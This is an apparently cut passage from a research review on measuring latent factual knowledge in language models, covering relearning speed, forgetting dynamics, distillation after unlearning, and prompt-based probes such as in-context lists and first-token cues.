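If a model can partly store a fact, the time it needs to learn that fact should depend on how well it already stores it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested this in January 2026 with their Llama model and 800 medical codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms. The code for "ataxia", for example, is HP:0001251.

Before training, the researchers drew 50 answers per term at full randomness and counted a term as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. Codes are much harder to guess than occupations. Even if every answer were a random pick from the roughly 19,000 real codes in the ontology, only about two of the 800 terms would count as latent by chance.

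The model gave the right code for 22 terms (2.8%) before training and had learned 71.9% of all terms after 20 epochs. Terms with latent knowledge took the model 2.9 epochs to learn on average, and terms without it took 11.4. The second figure is probably too low, because the model did not learn roughly 30% of those terms within the 20 epochs. By the end it had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others, although the paper's discussion section gives these shares as 100% and 60%. The model learned terms with latent knowledge fastest in epoch 2, when it gained 21.1% of them, and the others fastest in epoch 4, when it gained 9.7%.

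Among the terms with latent knowledge, those the model got right in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 epoch on average to fit, and the rest took 3.4. This supports the view that storage is a matter of degree, because a simple split between stored and missing facts would not predict a difference within the stored group.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi report a hazard ratio for latent knowledge of 2.6 in their abstract and 2.72 in their table (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 3.73). The ratio is an average over the 20 epochs. It did not stay constant because, as the curves show, the model had by epoch 10 stopped learning terms of which it had latent knowledge but was still learning others at epoch 20.

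They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor of learning speed, but the comparison is weak because the predictors are measured on different scales. The second predictor in the table, the number of diseases that experts have annotated with the term, has a ratio of 2.42 and a narrower interval, from 2.06 to 2.85. That ratio applies to each standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, whereas latent knowledge is either present or absent. Two terms two standard deviations apart would therefore differ by a factor of 2.42², or about 5.9. Popularity, as measured by annotations, may matter as much as latent knowledge or more, and it is another possible explanation for fast learning.

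For a second test, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, the equivalent for genes and proteins, and held back another 400. The model answered 21 of the held-back terms correctly from the start. Of the other 379, it gave the right code for 22 (5.8%) at some point during the 20 epochs, usually early, even though it never saw those codes in training. Nearly all of the 22 were among the roughly 40 terms with latent knowledge. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was 13.67, with a wide confidence interval (4.39 to 42.59) because there were so few cases.

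These 22 terms are better evidence of storage than any of the learning times, because the training did not supply the answer. But some of them may be borderline facts that the model happened to get right in one of 20 checks. The model also got 24 of the 43 Gene Ontology terms it had right at the start wrong at some point, and this happened more often with terms outside the training set.

### Reasoning back from speed to storage

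Both main studies identify facts that a model can produce in some samples, and find that it learns them sooner. A relearning test has to infer the reverse, that a fact learned quickly was already stored. It is also only useful for facts that sampling fails to find, since there is no need to train a model that has already given the right answer.

In the ontology study, the model learned terms with latent knowledge quickly, but learning a term within a few epochs was weak evidence of latent knowledge. The study's percentages imply that only about 60 of the 800 terms had latent knowledge and still needed learning. In epoch 4, the model gained about 70 of the terms without latent knowledge and at most 13 of the terms with it. If 50 samples are the standard for latent knowledge, inferring it from a term's appearance in epoch 4, well ahead of the overall average of 10.8, would be wrong more than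 four times out of five. A one-epoch limit would raise fewer false alarms but miss many terms with weak latent knowledge, which took 3.4 epochs on average.

Some of those 70 terms may still have been dormant, because 50 samples can easily miss a stored fact. If the model gives the right answer with probability p in each sample, the chance of missing it in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that is 61% with 50 samples and 20% with 160. Gekhman and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, favouring likely words. If a right word has a probability of 1% and a wrong one has 50%, the right word then appears on average at most once in 2,500 draws, so 160 samples would nearly always miss it. The *Inside-Out* results suggest that some facts are this hard to sample.

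Gekhman and colleagues checked their Unknown category by testing the model after fine-tuning it on other facts. It answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, compared with up to 17.2% of the WeaklyKnown ones, and they conclude that nearly all of the Unknown facts really were unknown. But a stored fact would also look unknown in this check if neither sampling nor training on other facts could bring it out, and a relearning test is meant to find such facts.

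The shape of the learning curves is also inconclusive. Of the terms for which it showed no latent knowledge, the model learned some by epoch 4 and others only at epoch 20 or later. The early ones may have been dormant and the late ones new, or all may have been new and some codes easier to learn than others.

An experiment that controls which facts the model has seen could settle whether relearning speed reveals stored facts that sampling misses. The experimenter would invent a large set of facts and put a randomly chosen half into the pretraining text, so that the two halves do not differ in popularity or difficulty. Further training on other material would then make the model stop stating many of the facts it had seen. The experimenter would keep only the seen facts for which several hundred samples never produce the right answer, and compare how fast the model learns them with how fast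 it learns facts from the unseen half. If it learned the seen facts faster, relearning speed would have revealed something that sampling missed. Zucchet and colleagues used invented people and fully controlled which ones the model saw, but they did not pick out facts that sampling had missed. Zhou's comparison of once-learned facts with matched new ones is closer to this design, but it would also have to be restricted to facts that never appear in samples.

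For existing models, the experimenter could use a second measure of storage that does not depend on sampling, such as the *Inside-Out* classifier or the passage-completion test by Calderon and colleagues. The experimenter would have to apply it before training begins, to facts that sampling misses. If the model then learned the facts marked as stored faster than unmarked facts of similar popularity and answer length, relearning speed would agree with an independent measure of storage.

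Another option is to make it hard for the model to store anything new during the test. In Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model, training only the attention layers taught the answer format but hardly any new facts, so a fact that appeared after such training probably didn't come from the training itself. The 1% of Unknown facts that the model learned this way may give a rough upper limit on how many dormant facts of that kind their 20 prompts had missed. But the test would miss a stored fact if the model needed changes in its feed-forward layers to state it again, which might be the case for some facts. The method may also be less reliable in larger models. An appendix reports that training the whole attention block still taught enough new facts to cause forgetting, and that only training a single part of the block avoided this.

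Relearning would detect nothing that sampling misses if the model fit facts it has never seen at least as fast as facts it has seen but never produces when sampled. Sampling would then be the better test, because it takes less compute and leaves the weights unchanged.

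## Why a hidden fact returns after little training

If later training has only blocked access to a stored fact, the fact should return quickly. One change to the weights can hide or reveal many facts at once, while each new fact needs its own change. Palit and colleagues worked out this difference in a small mathematical model and then looked for it in transformers.

### How new facts hide old ones

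The model is an associative memory, which links keys to answers like the matrix in Kaplan and colleagues' explanation of forgetting, except that a key here stands for the question as well as the subject. Questions about birthplaces all resemble one another, so keys have a part in common as well as a part of their own:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here kᵢ is the key of fact i, μ is a direction that all keys share, and eᵢ is a random direction specific to that fact. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies a key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales it to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a score for each possible answer.

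In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap between any two keys is close to α. A correction to one fact shifts the hidden states of the others in proportion to this overlap. If the network trains on n new facts, the hidden states of an old fact a and a new fact b change at these rates:

old fact: dhₐ/dt ≈ −α δ̄

new fact: dh_b/dt ≈ −α δ̄ − (1/n) δ_b

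The term δ_b is the error on fact b, and δ̄ is the average error over all the new facts. The factor 1/n appears because training averages over n facts, so each fact contributes 1/n of the update.

If α = 0.3, n = 1,000, and the shared and individual parts of each error both have size 1, the shared part moves every hidden state by 0.3 per unit of training time, while the individual part moves a new fact's own state by 0.001. At these rates, a shift of 3 takes 10 units of time along the common direction and 3,000 units, or 300 times as long, if it is specific to one fact. If the shared part of the error is half as large as the individual part, the factor is 150. These ratios describe only the start of training, since errors shrink as the network learns.

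The shared part is large only when the new facts need the same correction. Palit and colleagues ensured this by reusing the arrangement from their biography experiment, in which the new answers overlap with those of only one old set. In the small model, each old set draws its answers from one half of the possible answers, and the new facts use only the second half. Every new fact therefore shifted the scores in favour of answers in the second half. In simulations with 128 facts in each set, recall of old facts with answers in the first half fell to 17%. Yet for 93% of these facts, the correct answer still scored highest among first-half answers.

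An invented example shows why this damage is easy to undo. Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 8, the best wrong answer in its half scores 5, and the best answer in the other half scores 6. A common shift adds 3 to every answer in the other half, so a wrong answer now leads with 9. Training has to make up just over 1 point to put the correct answer back in front. If the network never stored the fact, the correct answer might score 2 and a confident wrong answer 8. Practice on other facts can't close that gap of 6, because it doesn't show which answer to raise.

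### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Old facts can return even when nobody retrains them, and the rescaling step is the reason. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of the fixed length and leaves less for the part of each hidden state that identifies the individual fact. At first this lowers the error on the new facts, whose individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new bindings, the shift drowns them out, and further training reduces it. For the length of the shift, s, Palit and colleagues derive:

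ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions and σ is the size of a hidden state's individual part. The margin γ_shared measures how strongly the common direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and γ_own is the same margin for the individual parts. The shift grows when σγ_shared > sγ_own and shrinks when σγ_shared < sγ_own.

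In the first steps, γ_shared is positive and starts the shift. It soon falls to about zero, because the common direction can pick out the right half of the answers but not the right answer within that half. After that, γ_own controls the shift. It is negative while the network is confidently wrong about the new facts, so the shift keeps growing, and it turns positive once the network has learned them, so the shift shrinks. Without the rescaling step, the equation has no γ_own term and the old facts stay hidden.

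Each old fact also picks up small changes from new facts whose individual directions happen to overlap with its own. Nothing in the equations reverses these changes, so they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors, causing the slow decline in recall that follows the recovery. When recall of the old facts was at its lowest, Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of the weight change from the small model, and recall rose from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same repair raised recall to only 91%, so by then some of the damage was specific to individual facts.

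Recall of the invented biographies followed the same sequence in a transformer. In a version with feed-forward layers, recall of the hidden set fell to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93%, and then declined to 75%. In a version with only attention layers, recall of the old facts fell further, to 12% at its lowest point, but the correct answer still ranked first within its half for 86% of them.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model with about a billion weights, on 422 facts, 87% of which it recalled before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on two kinds of new facts, invented people with randomly assigned details and real products with their manufacturers. At intervals they computed the change in each of 112 weight matrices since the start, removed the strongest direction from each change, and tested the edited model. The table shows recall at step 80, when training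 on the invented people had lowered it most, and at step 400.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, one direction removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, one direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

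Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The repair also made the model lose some of the new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier point in fine-tuning. To check, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with the unedited one at the point in training when both knew the same number of new facts. With real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%, so the edit had done more than reverse some of the fine-tuning.

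Recall of the old facts began to recover without help as training continued on new facts about invented people, but with real products it kept falling, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a product's name hints at its manufacturer, so the common direction keeps reducing the error and training never removes it. Their evidence comes from a single model, and the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways. If they are right, waiting for a fact to reappear during further training is an unreliable test of whether the model still stores it.

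### From recall to relearning speed

Palit and colleagues measured how recall changed while a model learned other facts. They did not count the steps needed to relearn a hidden fact, so any general conclusion about relearning speed is an inference from their equations.

If an experimenter retrains the network on 1,000 old facts that a common shift has hidden, all of them need the same correction. Their errors agree, so the correction enters every hidden state with weight α, which is 0.3 in the example above. If the network had never stored the facts, the shared correction could still teach it what kind of answer to give, but choosing the particular answer would depend on the part with weight 0.001. Hidden facts should therefore come back much sooner than the network could learn facts it had never stored.

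Two further results support this. When Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into every training batch of the small model, the lowest recall of the other old facts rose from 17% to 50%, much as practice on a few pairs restored the rest in Hinton and Plaut's network. In OLMo, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps, before the collapse. The model had answered 54 of the 422 questions wrongly at the start. In 47 of these, it already ranked the correct answer above every other possible answer, but ranked some text that wasn't an answer even higher. Every fact the model gained in those first steps came from these 47 dormant facts, though none of them was in the training data. A little practice at giving answers was enough to recover more than half of them.

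The argument is weaker when an experimenter retrains one fact at a time, as Zhou did. Then n is 1, the fact's own correction has weight 1, and the shared route is no longer faster. In the small model, including a single old fact in the training mix barely helped the others, because the network soon answered that fact correctly through the fact's own key and stopped correcting the common shift. Savings on a single fact would have to come from the smaller gap in the scores.

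The argument applies only when one change has hidden many facts together. Erosion affects each fact differently, so each needs its own repair, and a fact that has eroded far enough should take about as long to relearn as a new one.

### Copying the behaviour without the weights

If fast relearning depends on something left in the weights, a network with the same behaviour but different weights should not relearn the fact quickly. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this with distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network.

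Lee and colleagues trained a reference model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English, as a baseline with no exposure to Korean. They then made two students copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages. One student started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly, so behavioural tests could hardly have distinguished them.

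Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and plotted each model's error on unseen Korean text against the number of steps. They highlighted the learning rate that recovered the most at each point. The student that began with the reference weights improved quickly. The student that began with random weights stayed close to the English-only model, and both improved much more slowly. The order was the same at every learning rate. A parallel experiment, in which the models kept addition and subtraction and lost multiplication and division, gave the same result for accuracy.

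The two students had the same design, the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the extra speed in relearning must have come from their different starting weights. The comparison can't show exactly what those weights contributed. Korean and multiplication are broad skills, and a network could relearn a language quickly because it still has useful features for grammar and spelling, even if no particular fact survived.

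Lee and colleagues next replaced the English-only teacher with models unlearned by three different methods. One method raises the model's error on the forget set, another makes its predictions there uniform, and the third pushes its internal activations there in a random direction. All three unlearned models recovered quickly when trained on the forget set. Fresh students trained to copy them recovered more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

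Distillation slowed recovery the least when the third method was used on arithmetic. That teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction but still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right. The teacher that made its predictions uniform scored 80% and 1.3% on the same tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that a teacher that balances keeping and forgetting poorly is a poor source for distillation. Since the third method's teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, some of the unwanted ability was probably also visible in its outputs, where a student could copy it.

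Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial reset. They mixed the unlearned model's weights with random noise before distillation:

new weights = (1 − r) × unlearned weights + r × β × noise

At r = 0 the student keeps all the old weights, and at r = 1 with β = 1 it starts from scratch. With r = 0.6 and β = 0.1, it keeps 40% of each weight's value and adds noise at 6% of the usual starting size. At its strongest setting, the method made relearning as slow as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computation that retraining needs.

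These experiments did not test single facts, but the same method could help show whether a model stores a disputed one. Suppose a model learns the name of Love and Money's bassist in very few steps, and an experimenter suspects that it never stored the name and only benefits from knowing a lot about Scottish bands. A fresh student distilled from the model should inherit most of that general knowledge, because it shows in the teacher's answers to other questions. If the student learns the name as quickly as the teacher did, the speed probably did not come from a hidden link between the band and the name. If the student learns it much more slowly, that link was probably in the teacher's weights. But distillation copies probabilities, so a teacher that gives the right name a probability of 30% will pass it on. The test is therefore informative only about facts that hardly show in the outputs,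 which are the ones that sampling misses.

### When relearning is slower than starting from nothing

Fast relearning has a plausible mechanism, but slow relearning is harder to interpret. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied it with synthetic grammars, where they knew every rule the network had learned. Each 16-token sequence starts as a single symbol, which expands into two symbols, each of these into two more, and so on through four levels of rules. In the main experiment, each of 24 symbols had six possible expansions at every level. After pretraining a small transformer on the full grammar, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six, which removed half of the rules from the training data.

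The missing rules' share of the network's output soon fell from one half to almost zero, first at the bottom level and last at the root. But for orders of magnitude longer, a simple classifier could still read from the network's internal activations which symbol a missing rule stood for, and the network could still use those rules when they occurred in its input. Both abilities eventually declined.

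Luo and colleagues trace the two stages to two kinds of movement in the weights. Stopping the output needs a steady push in one direction, which moves the weights by about ηt after t steps at learning rate η. The representations are lost later through random fluctuations in the updates, which partly cancel and move the weights by only about η√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the network stop using the rules three times sooner and destroy their representations nine times sooner. Runs at three learning rates matched this prediction. When they added a penalty that held the weights close to their pretrained values, the network still stopped using the missing rules, but it kept the representations if the penalty was strong enough.

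The relearning test used copies of the network saved at different points in the fine-tuning. Each copy was trained on the full grammar again, and the test counted the steps until the missing rules made up 45% of the output at a given level, compared with 50% in the full grammar. The baseline was a network with random weights. In copies saved after the rules had disappeared from the output but before the representations decayed, the rules at the upper three levels returned faster than the random network learned them, and the advantage was largest at the root.

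The longer the fine-tuning that had hidden the rules, the longer the network took to relearn them. Relearning began to slow while the classifier could still read the rules almost perfectly, so the loss of the representations can't be the only cause. Over the same period, the network assigned less and less probability to the missing rules, and retraining had to reverse that drop as well. In the copy fine-tuned longest, only the root rules returned faster than in the random network, and the other three levels returned more slowly.

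By then the classifier could no longer read the rules, so the slow relearning in that copy is consistent with the rules being gone. At the bottom level, the random network learned in very few steps, and the fine-tuned network took longer from every starting point, including those where the classifier could still read the rules. The savings score was therefore negative even where the network still represented the rules. Relearning time depends both on how much a network still stores and on how strongly later training has suppressed it, so slow relearning does not by itself show that the knowledge is absent.

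This experiment used a single training run, and its baseline favors the fine-tuned copies because the random network had to learn the whole grammar, while the copies already knew the other half of the rules. A better baseline would have been a network trained only on that half and never exposed to the rest.

Luo and colleagues tested relearning on real text, using a model that had only ever seen English as a baseline. They pretrained a transformer on passages that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. When they returned to mixed text after 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it recovered only slightly faster than the English-only model. The English-only model itself learned French faster than a random network did. Compared with a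 random network, the fine-tuned model would therefore seem to have kept some of its French long after it had lost most of the advantage from its earlier French training.

### Teaching access without teaching the fact

Sometimes the model has never learned to answer in the form that the experimenter uses. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning a fact from learning to retrieve it by training two copies of a model in two stages. They used Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, and made-up capitals of made-up countries. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 capitals only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other copy saw the same capitals in five forms, including questions and a short form with a colon. In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements.

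Both copies then completed the statement correctly for more than 99% of the new capitals that Jang and colleagues tested. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a format neither copy had seen in training, the first copy got none right and the second got 97.7% right. The first copy had learned the facts as well as the second but could not produce them after a colon.

Jang and colleagues gave more practice on the facts by extending the second stage from 1,200 to 4,800 updates, but the first copy still scored zero on the list form in every run. Practice on the forms helped, even when the content was wrong or about something else. After a first stage in which a short colon form paired every country with another country's capital, the model correctly answered 63.9% of the list requests about the new capitals. After a first stage about currencies, it correctly answered 90%. Neither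 first stage contained any of the tested facts, so this training can only have changed access to them.

The difference lies in the model's hidden state just before the answer. Jang and colleagues took this state from a request that worked, inserted it into the list request that failed, and raised accuracy from zero to 96.3%. A state from a different country's request worked almost as well, at 95.1%, while a random state of the same size had no effect. Inserting the failing request's state into the statement cut accuracy there from 99.7% to 2.3%. Adding a single fixed direction to the failing request's state raised accuracy to 92.1%. As in Palit and colleagues' experiments, one direction shared by many facts strongly affects whether the model gives the answers, although here the direction comes from the wording of the request rather than from later training on other facts.

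A relearning test can go wrong in both directions because of this. An experimenter who trains a model on statements and tests it with list entries may never see a fact that the model learned long ago. One who trains on the exact question may mistake the model's adjustment to the question's form for recovery of the fact. It is safer to train the model on the form with other facts first, then test the target fact. If the model then answers correctly, the fact was already in the weights, apart from lucky guesses. The loss of WeaklyKnown facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments suggests keeping this training short.

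How much this matters depends on the model. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights answered 60.3% of the list requests without any practice on other forms, presumably because its pretraining data included many such lists. In Pythia, the block was often easy to avoid. When Jang and colleagues ended the list request with "is" instead of a colon, the copy that had scored zero gave the right capital 94.8% of the time, with no change to its weights.

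## What solved examples in the prompt can reveal

Solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context examples, can also bring out a fact without changing any weights. The experimenter lists pairs that share one relation, such as people and their birth years, and ends the list with a new subject. The prompt doesn't contain the target answer, so if the model completes the list correctly, the answer came either from its weights or from clues in the examples. The same conclusion doesn't follow after training on the fact itself, because the training text contains the answer.

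### A list with no question

SliCK also uses solved examples, four to a prompt, but follows them with a question. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) left out any description of the task and kept a sentence template for each relation. Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, removed the sentences as well. Their prompt has the form

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

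where each x is a subject, each y is its answer, and the last x is the subject under test. "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" should lead to 1879. One reason for dropping the sentences is that wording can leak information. In earlier work on the offices people held, "x is elected y" produced more right answers than "x has the position of y", possibly because "elected" rules out jobs such as professor.

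When a prompt lists only names and years, the solved examples have to convey the question as well as the form of the answer. Khan and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg, which is 1939. After two solved sentences, the model completed "Peter Grünberg was born in" with 1939, even when the years in the examples were wrong or the people were unknown to the model. In a bare list, one correct example, "Albert Einstein 1879", led to 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize. Four correct examples led to 1939. When three of the four years were wrong, the answer was 2007 again, and with four placeholder names it was 2022. The weights were the same throughout, so the wrong answers do not mean that the model lacked the birth year.

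To find out how many examples a model needs, Khan and colleagues tested several models on the birth years of 900 Nobel laureates, drawing the examples at random five times. Accuracy rose and varied less as the number of examples grew, and the more accurate models needed fewer. The team used 50 examples in all later experiments.

They also gave Mistral 7B a list of 200 laureates paired with years and recorded the probability of the correct year at each position. The probability rose along the list and levelled off at about 0.85. Replacing 40 of the pairs with invented people and years hardly affected the other pairs, but giving 40 real laureates wrong years sharply lowered the probabilities of the correct years around them. Both results held whether the 40 pairs were scattered through the list or grouped in one block. This comparison tests the effect of order only in a limited way, since it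 does not show what happens when the same correct examples appear in a different sequence. The results do mean that an experimenter can build a long list without first checking which examples the model knows, but has to check that the examples are true.

### How much more the examples bring out

Khan and colleagues compared bare lists with worded prompts on 12 relations, using four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. People wrote some of the prompts, and software extracted others from text. In free answering, a model was correct if the right answer appeared in the text it generated. In multiple choice, the right answer had to have the highest probability among 100 candidates from the same relation, so a random pick would be right 1% of the time.

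| Scoring | Prompts written by people | Prompts extracted by software | Bare list of 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answering | 45% | 32% | 61% |
| Multiple choice | 71% | 50% | 78% |

The gain over prompts written by people is 16 points in free answering and 7 in multiple choice, where the form of the answer doesn't matter. More than half of the gain therefore seems to come from showing the model how to answer. The remaining 7 points may partly reflect poor wording in the human-written prompts. The researchers picked three of these prompts per relation at random, and their appendix lists "is represented by music label" as a prompt for the relation "manufacturer". When they inserted phrases between the subjects and answers of the examples for one relation, the bare list did as well as the worded one, or better in some models, so the solved examples seem to matter more than the absence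 of wording.

Khan and colleagues then tested 49 models on 20,000 facts from 50 relations. Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones of the same family, as expected if the test measures stored facts. But some of the date scores are suspiciously high. The models averaged 99% on publication dates and 98% on the dates when organisations and other things began, against 67% on dates of birth. An average of 99% means that even the weakest model scored above 60% on publication dates. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, averaged only 33% across all relations and is unlikely to store most of the publication dates in the test. Khan and colleagues do not explain the result. The correct date may have been written differently from the other 99 options, or the subject's name may have contained the year. Either would let a model pick the right date without having stored it.

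### How a list gives an answer away

A list can also lead a model to a correct answer by showing it a pattern. Suppose an experimenter invents a sailing event and prompts a model with "Third Marrow Bay Regatta 1962, Fourth Marrow Bay Regatta 1966, Fifth Marrow Bay Regatta 1970, Sixth Marrow Bay Regatta". The model replies 1974, which is correct in the invented history, but it cannot have stored that fact. The examples showed it the format (a bare four-digit number) and the answer type (a year, not a place), and their even spacing let it work out the year.

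The experimenter can keep the examples from revealing the answer by drawing them from unrelated events whose years follow no sequence. The experimenter can also ask about an exception to a sequence. If the organisers postponed the seventh regatta from 1978 to 1979, a model that continues the pattern will answer 1978, so a model that answers 1979 has probably stored the date.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that examples mainly helped BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, recognise what type of answer to give. The study compared "Jobs was born in ___" with the same sentence preceded by "Obama was born in Hawaii." Among the candidates of the right type, adding the example moved the correct answer up or down the ranking almost at random. BERT is much smaller than the models that Khan and colleagues compared. The 7-point gain in multiple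 choice suggests that examples can do more in newer models, because all 100 candidates there came from the same relation, so knowing the answer type should help little in choosing between them.

A model can also be right because it guesses common answers. Cao and colleagues built a set of questions in which no correct answer was much more common than any other. BERT still gave one of its five most frequent answers for each relation to 52% of the questions, although the five most common correct answers applied to only 8%. Its accuracy was 16%, compared with 30% on a standard benchmark where a few answers dominate. Roughly half of its apparent knowledge on the benchmark may therefore have come from its frequent answers happening to match the benchmark's. Solved examples could increase this effect by showing the model which answers are common.

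An experimenter can estimate how many correct answers come from guessing by putting the same examples before questions about subjects the model does not know. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) collected guesses by asking about subjects whose pages had an average view rate of 1,000 or less, on the assumption that models are unlikely to have memorised facts about them. That assumption is risky for the strongest models, since Gemini-3-Pro encoded nearly all facts even from rarely visited pages in the study by Calderon and colleagues. Invented subjects are safer, but their names must not give the answer away. For example, a model could guess the native language of an invented Giulia Ferrante from her name. In Khan and colleagues' test, the models averaged 88% on native languages and 12% on who taught whom, and clues in the names may explain part of that difference.

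### Supplying the first token of the answer

The first-token cue that Sok and colleagues used gives the model part of the answer. The prompt already contained five solved questions, so the cue was not needed to teach the format.

Starting the model's reply with a random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models. In two Llama 3.1 models, starting with the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. In the smaller of the two, starting with "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than one point. These checks rule out a general benefit from starting the reply for the model, but the correct token could still help by narrowing down the answer.

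Sok and colleagues tested this on questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and swapped the first tokens. If one answer is Paris and the other London, the model answers both questions twice, once starting with "P" and once with "L", so each start is right for one question and wrong for the other. This cancels the effect of first tokens that almost determine what follows, as "Leon" does with "ardo". In the main analysis, the model's probabilities for the two starts before any cue differed by a factor of at most 2.7.

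The smaller Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, abandoned its original answer on 74% of the questions after the correct start and on 78% after the wrong one, so a changed answer is not evidence that the model stores the fact. The model's confidence in the rest of the answer did differ between the two starts, measured by how far it concentrated its probability on a few tokens. By this measure, the models favoured the correct start on 60 to 67% of questions. Choosing the more confident of the two completions made 25.3% of the Llama model's answers match the reference exactly, compared with 15.3% without a cue and 30.1% with the correct start every time.

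In tests by Sok and colleagues, the cue helped more when several answers began with it than when only one did, which suggests that it does more than give the answer away. They compared the cue with the best answer the model could reach from its own likely openings. On questions where the correct opening was not among these, the cue was about 8 points better when its token began only one answer in the dataset, and 10 to 16 points better when 2 to 20 answers shared it. The model has to use the question to choose among several answers with the same opening.

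A model could still make the right choice through general knowledge. If the wrong start leads to Lhasa and the correct one to Paris, a model that doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might be more confident in Paris because it is a more plausible host. The control matches the answer type and the probability of the first token, but not the plausibility of the whole answer. Matching on narrower types, such as cities instead of locations, reduced the share of question pairs that favoured the correct starts only from 72.2% to 68.8%, so broad types don't explain much of the effect. Running the control on facts that a model is known never to have seen would show how much of the preference comes from plausibility, but nobody has done this yet.

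The cue also tends to correct errors that the model can avoid by reasoning. Of the errors it corrected in the smaller Llama 3.1 model, 77% also disappeared in at least one of 16 sampled attempts with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 59% of all errors. But one success in 16 attempts is a lenient standard because, as Calderon and colleagues note, more varied attempts raise the chance of a correct answer without improving access to stored knowledge.

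Without help, the model seldom finds the right start. Sok and colleagues made the same Llama model begin its answer with each of 36 letters and digits. For 64% of the questions, at least one of the answers was right, but choosing the answer that the model assigned the highest probability raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%.

### What prompts and fine-tuning can each reach

| Test | What the experimenter supplies | What it can bring out | What it can leak |
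|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | Other pairs with the same relation | Facts that the model misses because it misreads the question or the expected form of the answer | Format, answer type, common answers, patterns |
| First-token cue | The opening of the answer | Facts for which the model starts with the wrong token | Part of the answer, sometimes enough to identify it |
| Fine-tuning on the fact | The whole answer | Facts that no prompt brings out, including those that later training has strongly suppressed | The fact itself, which the model can learn during the test |

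A prompt can only use what the weights already compute. If a common shift has favoured one half of the possible answers, as in Palit and colleagues' small model, examples from the other half might push the scores back. But they can't raise one answer above the others in that half unless the weights already link it to the subject. Fine-tuning can create that link, so it can restore more correct answers, but it gives weaker evidence that the model had stored those facts.

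Completing a list of examples correctly may also show less than answering an ordinary question correctly. Khan and colleagues give the example "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany", which a model may complete with "Berlin". This shows that the model links Germany to Berlin in the way it links France to Paris, but not that it associates this relation with the word "capital".

Failure is harder to interpret because a model can miss facts that it has just stated. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, took factual and mathematical questions that models had answered correctly and changed the wording, format, context or language. With added context, the country given for Acolman, a Mexican municipality, changed from Mexico to Pakistan. In another language, the broadcaster given for the television series *Zoey 101* changed from Nickelodeon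 to MTV. Shi and colleagues also measured how much the model's internal state just before the answer varied between versions of a question. Qwen2.5 7B answered 83.8% of the changed questions correctly when that state was stable and 66.3% when it was not, so it missed about one in six even in the stable group.

Giving a model the correct first token can also make it fail on questions it had answered correctly without that cue. The smaller Llama 3.1 model failed on 5.5% of such questions, and the smallest Gemma model failed on 37%.

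Training a model to follow instructions can also lower its score on bare lists. Gemma 7B scored 75% before such training and 51% after, and Llama 2 70B fell from 85% to 74%. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the training reduces how much knowledge can be extracted. The models may have lost the facts, or they may only have become worse at continuing a bare list. The same uncertainty applies to an unlearned model, which may fail with solved examples and still recover the facts after a little fine-tuning.

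## How quickly unlearned facts come back when they are taught again

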